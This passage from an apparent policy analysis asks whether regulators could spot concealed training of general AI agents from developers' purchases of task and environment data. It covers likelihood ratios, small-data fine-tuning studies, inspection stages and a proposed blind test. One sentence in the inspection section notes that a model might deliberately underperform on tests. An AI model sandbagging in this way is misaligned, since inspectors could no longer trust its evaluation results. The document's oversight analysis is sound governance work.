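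**A mismatch between the orders and the declared product** is the only one of the six features that bears directly on concealment, but it has innocent explanations, such as an unannounced product. Kourabi and Patel also describe startups that train models for other companies, to close support tickets or extract data from financial filings. These startups' orders would fit their clients' businesses better than their own. Some clients may instead buy directly from a vendor. Mercor's customers include the financial companies Citi, Ramp and Blue Owl, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

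### Large labs have nearly every feature

Most of these features still overlap, because a large lab with an ordinary general product is likely to have nearly all of them. Suppose 20 of the 198 innocent developers are such labs, and each has the first five features. Suppose also that each of the other 178 has a 5% chance of having any given feature, and each violator has a 90% chance.

Each feature then appears in about 29 innocent developers, so its likelihood ratio is about 6.2. The ratio for all five features together is 5.8, slightly less than for one alone, because all 20 labs have all five but only 59% of violators do. Multiplying the five separate ratios would give almost 9,000, wrongly suggesting near-certain proof.

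The monitor can get a better result by also considering each developer's declared product. If the 20 labs openly sell general agents under licence, the monitor can exclude them and look for the same features among the other 180 developers. One feature then flags about nine innocent developers and 1.8 violators, so 17% of those flagged are violators. With two independent features, the figure would be 78%. However, the monitor will miss any violator among the licensed labs.

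### How strong is each feature?

The strengths in the next table are judgements, and no one has measured them on real orders. The second-to-last column refers to agent training of any kind, and the last column refers to the training of long-horizon general agents.

| Feature | Ordinary tool-use or coding data | Agent training | Common innocent explanation | Any agent | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
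| Tool calls | Nearly always | Nearly always | Any modern chatbot | None | None |
| No user directing the steps | Rare | Usual | Narrow back-office software | Strong | Weak |
| Sandbox with verifier | Vendor may use them to make the data | Usually delivered to the buyer | Benchmarking, narrow agents | Strong | Weak |
| Minimum pass rate on the buyer's model | Rare | Common, though the buyer may apply it after delivery | Training a narrow model | Moderate | Weak |
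| Tasks that take a person days | Absent | Increasingly common | Coding agents on open sale | Strong | Moderate |
| Screen recordings or copied applications | Single labelled screenshots | Whole tasks | Form-filling, software testing, accessibility | Strong | Moderate |
| High price, secrecy or an intermediary | Sometimes | Common | Protection from competitors | Weak | None |
| Unrelated occupations | Questions and short requests | Whole jobs | General chatbot | Weak | Moderate |
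| Several applications in one task | Rare | Increasingly common | Office assistant | Strong | Moderate |
| AI-research tasks | Short code examples | Whole experiments | Tools for machine-learning engineers, evaluation | Moderate | Moderate |
| Thousands of sandboxes at once | For checking data | For large-scale training | Software testing, data generation | Moderate | Weak |
| Repeat orders aimed at failures | Common | Common | Product improvement | Weak | Weak |
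| Orders that don't fit the declared product | Sometimes | Sometimes | Unannounced product, work for clients | Weak | Weak |

Only the mismatch in the last row counts as moderate evidence of a concealed breach, because honest developers openly buy everything in the other rows.

### Two invented buyers

The first buyer sells a coding assistant that can also work unattended. It orders 2,000 repository tasks, a quarter of which would take a programmer two days. Many combine a code editor with an issue tracker. Another 100 tasks are machine-learning experiments, because many of its customers do that kind of work. The contract sets a minimum pass rate on the company's own model. The company rents 3,000 sandboxes, and every month it orders new tasks like the ones its model failed.

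The second buyer has assured a regulator that it makes only a tool for reading invoices. It places a single order for 120 bookkeeping, recruitment and event-planning tasks in a simulated company, with a sandbox and a verifier. Each task would take a person about two days. The model has to use email, a browser and a spreadsheet without help from a user.

A simple score gives one point for a weak feature, two for a moderate one and three for a strong one, using the "general agent" column. Adding points corresponds to multiplying likelihood ratios, so the score exaggerates the evidence when features tend to occur together. Grouping such features and counting only the strongest in each group roughly corrects for this. The score leaves out the mismatch because it concerns what the buyer has declared.

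| Group | Coding company | Invoice-tool developer |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes, verifiers and other training arrangements | 1 | 1 |
| Long or complex tasks | 2 | 2 |
| Unrelated occupations | 0 | 2 |
| AI research | 2 | 0 |
| **Total by group** | **5** | **5** |
| Total if every feature counts | 11 | 8 |
| Do the orders fit the declared product? | Yes | No |

When every feature is counted, the coding company looks more suspicious, mostly because it trains models on a larger scale. Grouping the features produces a tie, but a small change in the judgements would break it. The buyer that deserves a question can be identified from its answer to the regulator, but not from either total.

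The invoice-tool developer may still be innocent. It could be training a model for a client or testing whether to enter a new market. It also bought the long tasks, multiple applications and unrelated occupations as one product, so together they may be little more evidence than a single unusual feature. The chance of a violation would then be about 17%, using the illustrative figures for the 180 developers.

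### Can a small order be enough?

An order as small as the second buyer's 120 tasks could still be for agent training, so a monitor has reason not to ignore it. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a large open model, on 78 trajectories. Sixty of the requests came from working developers and researchers, and the team derived the other 18 from code changes on GitHub. Four doctoral students worked on each request with GPT-5 until they completed it. The trajectories averaged 42,400 tokens, and the longest had 152,000.

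The model's score on AgencyBench, a test of long coding and research projects, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning the same model on 10,000 examples from another collection raised its score only to 47.8%. At the usual prices for reinforcement-learning tasks, 78 tasks would cost $15,600 to $156,000.

There are good reasons to discount the result. AgencyBench has only ten tasks, and some of the LIMI researchers created it. The test used the same command-line program as the training examples. The paper's example of a request, building the board game Gomoku, is also one of the ten test tasks, so training and testing may have been very similar. The average of seven scores from outside benchmarks rose only from about 42 to 46 with the command-line program, and from 48.7 to 50.0 without it. GLM-4.5's developer had designed it for agent work, so the 78 examples may mostly have drawn out abilities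 it already had.

Later studies support a weaker version of the claim. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) trained GLM-4.6 on 239 trajectories, each based on a chain of related code changes, and raised its average score on six tests from 0.441 to 0.475. Training it on 66,000 trajectories from *SWE-smith* instead lowered the score to 0.373. Most of the *SWE-smith* trajectories came from an older model, so GLM-4.6 may have learned some of that model's weaknesses. The 239 trajectories improved three smaller models by no more than 0.012.

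*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) reports that after training on fewer than 1,000 trajectories, GLM-4.7 wrote code for HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system, that compiled 61.3% of the time. In October, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) described a model that scored three points higher on command-line tasks than a rival built on the same base model, using less than a tenth as many training trajectories.

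Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning of Code Agents*, found that the number of trajectories mattered more than how they were selected. Doubling the data from 500 to 1,000 trajectories reduced a model's prediction error by about 12.7%, while choosing the best trajectories instead of random ones made less than 1% difference. At 2,000 trajectories, careful selection reduced the error by 3.6%. The 7-billion-parameter model was too weak to solve many real coding tasks, so Han measured how well it predicted good trajectories instead of how many tasks it completed.

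The experiments suggest that a small order can noticeably improve a strong model that already has some agent training, but helps a weak one much less. A minimum order size would therefore be a bad filter, especially when anyone can download a strong open model. The size of an order can also understate the amount of training. Mehta and colleagues had another model generate 3,000 successful trajectories from their 363 tasks, then used the same tasks for reinforcement learning. But second and third passes of reinforcement learning made the results worse, so a developer that starts with a small order may soon need new tasks.

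A developer may not buy its tasks from vendors. OpenAI is building its own team to produce human data, so many of its orders could stop appearing in vendors' records. There is also no invoice for tasks that a developer's own models write, which is how DeepSeek gets most of its tasks.

### Yesterday's unusual order

The features also separate the two kinds less well as honest developers adopt them. Mehta and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners in which 68% of deployed agents took ten or fewer steps before a person intervened. A task with 30 to 40 rounds of tool calls looks unusual compared with those products. But one founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments were already moving from simple failing tests to imitations of a programmer's whole working setup. By November 2026, Huxiu was reporting that market demand had moved from labels to tasks, environments and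 verifiers.

Suppose 90% of violators order tasks that span several applications. If 5% of innocent developers do the same, the likelihood ratio is 18. The ratio falls to 3 if 30% do, and to 1.5 if 60% do. A monitor that still used 18 in the last case would estimate a 15% chance that a flagged developer was a violator, when the true chance was 1.5%. To avoid this error, the monitor would need new figures on innocent buyers every year.

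The mix of buyers may change as well. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from developers of large general models. The company expects AI startups and large corporations to bring in more revenue than those developers by 2028. If Mercor is right, many more banks and retailers will order agent tasks for their own use, and a mismatch between a buyer's orders and its main business will become more common.

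### What if the orders stop?

Some industry observers suggest watching for a sudden fall in purchases of expert data. If a lab's models could write their own tasks, grade their own attempts and learn from the results, the lab would need fewer outside experts. Its orders might then drop at several unconnected vendors at once, and outsiders could notice this before the lab announced anything.

No general fall in demand was visible in late 2026. Mercor's revenue rose 70% from a year earlier to $614 million in the first half of the year, and The Information still reported growing demand in November.

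If purchases did fall, self-training models would be only one possible reason. A vendor with a few very large customers can lose a lot of business if one of them pauses or leaves. Meta paused its work with Mercor after a security incident in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. Labs that have started to measure the return on their data may drop poor suppliers, and labs with new in-house teams need fewer suppliers. A lab could also be moving its money from written answers to environments, which would look like a fall only if purchases were measured by the number of experts.

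Contractors are poorly placed to tell these explanations apart. The Chinese news site Ifeng describes a Mercor contractor who joined several hundred people writing requests, model answers and grading criteria. Managers called the buyer only "the client". The project paused two days after the contractor started work and ended a few days later, without warning. Within days, Mercor offered the contractor another job. A monitor who relied on such reports would see many sudden falls that had nothing to do with a breakthrough.

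Other evidence could help explain why a lab's orders fell. A security incident should mainly reduce orders at the vendor concerned, and an in-house team should show up in job advertisements. A lab short of money would probably cut its spending on computing too. Self-training would be a more likely explanation if the lab's orders fell at every vendor while it hired no data staff, spent more on computing and kept releasing better models. Even then, the lab might only have switched to the kind of automated task-writing that DeepSeek was already using in 2025.

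A monitor would also have to decide in advance how to interpret a fall in orders. If it treats rising orders as a sign of agent training and falling orders as a sign of something more advanced, no purchasing record could count in a developer's favour.

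## What could a regulator or inspector do with such a signal?

A monitor also has to decide what to do about orders that look suspicious. It could ask the buyer about them, ignore them, or require developers to declare such orders in advance.

### Ask, ignore or declare

Asking a developer about a purchase takes little effort, and an inspector can do it before there is a model to test. If a missed violation would do great harm, even an alarm that is wrong nine times out of ten can justify a letter to the developer. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar approach for hardware, in which banks would flag large or unusual purchases of AI chips and investigators would compare them with customs records.

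The case for ignoring purchases is that lawful buying is too common and violators can too easily avoid buying. Violators would stop placing orders if they knew a regulator was reading them, so the signal would get worse the more the regulator used it. Inspectors might do better to watch the chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that computing hardware is easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms because it is physical. This is a reason to start with chips, but it doesn't quite justify ignoring all other evidence.

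Under a tools-only rule, developers would declare every purchase of a defined kind and its purpose, and vendors would declare the same sales. Buying a simulated company would then no longer be suspicious in itself. The inspector would instead check whether the declarations were correct and whether they were complete, which is how international nuclear inspectors divide their work.

Honest mistakes would still cause false alarms. Suppose 198 innocent developers each declare ten purchases a year, and one entry in 100 disagrees with the vendor's entry by accident. About 19 developers would then have a mismatch, but most could clear it up by sending the invoice. A more serious weakness is that a developer could declare a purchase accurately but lie about its purpose, since a claim like "for benchmarking only" is hard to disprove on the day of the sale.

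Anyone looking for concealed breaches should ignore purchases until a tools-only rule exists. Once it does, declarations would probably be the best basis for enforcing it, because an inspector can prove that a particular statement is false much more easily than that a pattern of orders shows wrongdoing.

### Purchases among the other checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for one country to check that another is following rules on large-scale AI. Three monitor computing, through security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024)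 describes similar methods, including registers of chips, inspections of data centres and re-running part of a declared computing job to check that it happened as stated.

Neither report relies on purchases of training data. Baker and colleagues suggest using information from suppliers of data-centre equipment, who might reveal a hidden site. Two of their other supplementary checks are more relevant to training-data purchases. A financial audit would test whether an organisation's cash flows add up, and could turn up payments to an environment vendor. A "sanity check" would test whether a claimed activity makes sense for the organisation. Their example of a doubtful claim is a major AI company saying it spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. The same kind of doubt would arise if a developer of invoice-reading tools bought event-planning tasks.

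In the scheme Baker and colleagues propose, developers would also declare their models, training data and training code. Inspectors could then look for office tasks in the training data, including tasks the developer had built in-house or downloaded for free. They would mainly use purchase records to check whether the declaration was complete. If a vendor had delivered 300 office tasks and the declared data contained none of them, the developer would have to explain where they went.

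The scheme covers only computing on the scale of thousands of advanced chips running for months. Baker and colleagues say it could verify a rule about 90% of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily one about all of it. The 78 trajectories in the LIMI experiment came to about 3.3 million tokens, far too few to detect at that scale.

Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of general text, and say that later stages may need attention in the future. Nearly all of what vendors sell in this market is for those later stages. Purchase records could therefore add the most there, where the checks on computing are weakest.

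An inspector could learn more from employees than from invoices, because employees know whether the developer trained on the tasks or only tested with them. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, by Baker and colleagues' count, and Google's paper on Gemini named 1,254. But a violator might confine the work to a small, trusted group, and AI is taking over more of the engineering once done by people who could be witnesses.

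### Could Dagher's categories find the agents?

Writing in the legal publication Lawfare, Dagher proposes a rule on the sales themselves. The US Department of Justice already restricts sales of Americans' bulk personal data to China and other "countries of concern", and Dagher would have the president extend the programme to "AI development services". Vendors could not sell anything in the covered categories to listed Chinese developers, some of which reportedly buy from American vendors now. Before selling to anyone else, a vendor would have to establish who really owned the customer and what the data would be used to train, and it would be liable if it ignored obvious warning signs.

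The categories would range from reasoning traces written by experts to reinforcement-learning environments, and an agency would keep the list up to date. Dagher doesn't offer a test for telling agent training from tool-use data. Applying the two named categories to some familiar orders shows how they would do:

| Order | Covered? | Material for training an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 function calls | Probably not | Not by themselves |
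| A tax expert's reasoning on 1,000 questions | Yes | No |
| Mathematics problems with automatic scoring | Perhaps | No |
| 5,000 customer-service conversations like APIGen-MT's | Unclear | Yes, a narrow one |
| 300 office tasks in a simulated company | Yes | Yes |
| Similar office tasks, free to download | No | Yes |

The categories include too much and miss too much as a test for agent training, but they were written for another purpose, which is to keep valuable data away from Chinese labs. A tax expert's reasoning is valuable whether the buyer is making a chatbot or an agent. Under Dagher's plan, the buyer's identity makes a sale unlawful.

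Dagher's rule exempts openly available material because the emergency powers behind the data programme don't allow the president to regulate "informational materials" directly. It instead covers data that vendors make to a customer's specification. A tools-only rule with the same exemption would let a developer train an agent on Xiaomi's free environments without telling anybody.

The duty to know the customer would be more useful to a monitor than the categories. The government has just imposed part of such a duty on computing. A rule issued on 16 November requires overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China and Russia to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Data vendors should find this easier than data centres do because, as Dagher points out, vendors have only a handful of well-known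 customers.

A vendor will find it harder to learn what the data will train, since customers often don't say. The vendor could ask for a signed statement of intended use, which would turn Dagher's duty into a form of declaration. Under a tools-only rule, the customer should also state whether the model will work without a user directing its steps, because this separates autonomous agent training from ordinary tool use better than any product category name does.

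Dagher expects whistleblowers to help with enforcement. Under existing law, they receive 10% to 30% of the penalties in cases under the same emergency powers, from a $300 million pool. The large vendors employ tens of thousands of contractors, but those contractors may know the buyer only as "the client". If so, they could describe the tasks to an inspector but not say whether the sale broke a rule.

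### From a letter to an inspection

Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first when evidence is ambiguous, and using more intrusive measures only if doubts remain. The invented example of the invoice-tool developer, with its 120 two-day tasks, shows how this could work for purchases.

The inspector would first ask what the tasks were for and which models they had been used with. The most convincing evidence would be a document written before the inquiry, such as a client's contract or a plan for a new product. Arms-control treaties have often assigned such questions to a standing commission of experts, which can settle misunderstandings before they become accusations. A similar body for AI would also learn what normal orders look like.

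If the answer was poor, the inspector would read some of the tasks and their verifiers, perhaps 20. If 12 of the 120 tasks were of a forbidden kind, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. The inspector would have to draw the sample, because a developer could choose 20 harmless tasks.

Confidentiality is difficult at this stage because the tasks are the evidence, and somebody has to read them. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to rule out a forbidden training run, but not enough to see exactly what the developer is working on. Baker and colleagues discuss using reviewers who work in physical isolation and can send out very little information, or AI auditors whose memory can be wiped afterwards. For 20 office tasks, a reviewer in a locked room who reports only "directed by a user" or "not directed by a user" would probably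 be enough.

The inspector could next compare the purchased tasks with what the finished product can do. If a product sold as an invoice reader can also organise a conference unaided, that would be strong evidence against its developer. The inspector should also test the underlying model, connected to a basic agent program, because the developer could hide an agent behind a product that accepts only invoices. Scher and Thiergart explain how a cryptographic fingerprint could help confirm that the tested model is the one in use. They also warn that a developer, or the model itself, might deliberately make the model perform badly, so failing at a task would be weaker evidence than succeeding. The inspector might also have to wait months before there is a model to test.

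An inspection of the developer would come last. Wasil and colleagues list interviews, audits of documents and training records, and possibly code reviews as methods. Training records could show whether the developer updated a model on the tasks or only tested one, which an order cannot show. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such visits at short notice when a breach is suspected. A determined violator could still do the training in a separate company not registered as an AI developer.

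The steps before the inspection would remove most of the innocent developers. Suppose the monitor starts with the refined alarm, which flags 10% of innocent developers. Suppose also that the letter clears 80% of those and the task review clears half of the rest, while each step wrongly clears one violator in ten.

| Stage | Innocent developers left | Violators left | Share that are violators |
|---|---|---|---|
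| After the alarm | 19.8 | 1.8 | 8% |
| After the letter | 4.0 | 1.6 | 29% |
| After the task review | 2.0 | 1.5 | 42% |

On these invented figures, the monitor would inspect three or four developers a year and find a violation in almost half of them, but the average number of violators who escape would rise from 0.2 to about 0.5.

Baker and colleagues list two further responses: pausing a developer's computing during an investigation and imposing partial penalties for ambiguous violations. Purchases alone could hardly justify either. When only 8% of flagged developers are violators, partial penalties would fall mostly on innocent developers.

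### What it would cost lawful firms

Most of the harm would come from lost secrecy. If a developer had paid $600,000 for exclusive use of 300 tasks, a leak could destroy $450,000 to $480,000 of that value, because exclusive tasks cost four to five times as much as others. Leaked orders would also show competitors which skills the developer was working on, the worry that drove several labs away from Scale. A regulator that held every developer's orders would be a tempting target for spies.

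Delay could do as much harm. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 30% in six weeks. If a developer's order waited that long for approval, some of the tasks might become too easy to train on. Reporting purchases after delivery would avoid this, but the training might be over before anyone asked about it.

The rule would hurt small firms most. Many vendors have so few customers that they would have to spread the cost of a compliance officer over a handful of sales. Such a vendor could go out of business if one customer moved its work in-house to avoid the paperwork. The largest labs could easily do that, but a new lab without a data team could not. Regulators would then be monitoring the developers least able to build a dangerous agent. A minimum order value would spare some small buyers, but it would also exempt the small orders that can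 noticeably improve a strong model.

### A blind test

Before imposing these costs, a regulator could find out how well anyone can tell the orders apart. Vendors and developers would supply past orders to a neutral organisation, along with training records showing what the developer had done with each one. The organisation would remove names and anything else that identified the buyer, then mix up the orders. Analysts would sort them, working separately, into four groups:

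- ordinary tool-use or coding data
- training for a narrow agent
- training for a long-horizon general agent
- testing only

Each analyst would also rate their confidence, so that the organisation could calculate error rates for both a cautious alarm and a sensitive one. Some analysts should see only the invoice, others the full specification, and others a sample of tasks as well. Comparing their results would show how much confidential material an inspector needs to see. If analysts did as well with the specification alone as with the tasks, inspectors would not need to examine tasks in a locked room.

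The number of orders needed depends on the error rate and on how precisely the regulator wants to know it. For a rate *p* and a margin of error *m*, with the usual 95% confidence, a standard approximation is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

| Expected false-alarm rate | Margin of error | Innocent orders needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 percentage points | 385 |
| 10% | 5 percentage points | 139 |
| 10% | 3 percentage points | 385 |
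| 1% | 0.5 percentage points | 1,522 |

The detection rate needs its own sample. If analysts recognise about 90% of agent-training orders, a sample of 139 such orders would give a margin of error of five percentage points. A first test could therefore use about 280 orders, half for training agents and half for other purposes. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the likelihood ratio would be 9. With both rates at the ends of their margins, the ratio could range from about 6 to 19. This estimate is imprecise, but it would be enough to distinguish a useful signal from one like the 80% alarm, whose ratio was barely above 1.

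These numbers are right only if every order is independent, but orders from one buyer tend to be alike. If each buyer supplied *k* orders with a correlation of *r* between them, the organisation would have to multiply the sample by 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*. With ten orders per buyer and a correlation of 0.2, it would need 2.8 times as many orders. 400 innocent orders from 40 buyers would then be equivalent to about 143 independent ones, enough for a margin of five points but not three. Adding buyers would help much more than adding orders from the same buyers.

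The test would measure how well analysts recognise agent training and how often they mistake narrow agents for general ones. To cover concealed breaches, a second round would have to use disguised orders. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which researchers take turns inventing ways to evade a check and ways to catch the evasion. One team could disguise orders, for example by splitting long tasks into short ones or describing desktop recordings as tool-use data, and the analysts would try to detect them.

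The main practical difficulty would be getting the orders. Developers would probably be more willing to share two-year-old orders than current ones, but the market has changed so much that analysts who did well on orders from 2024 might do badly on those from 2026. A compromise would be to collect orders as developers place them, seal them for six months and then run the test. The organisation would have to repeat the test every year.
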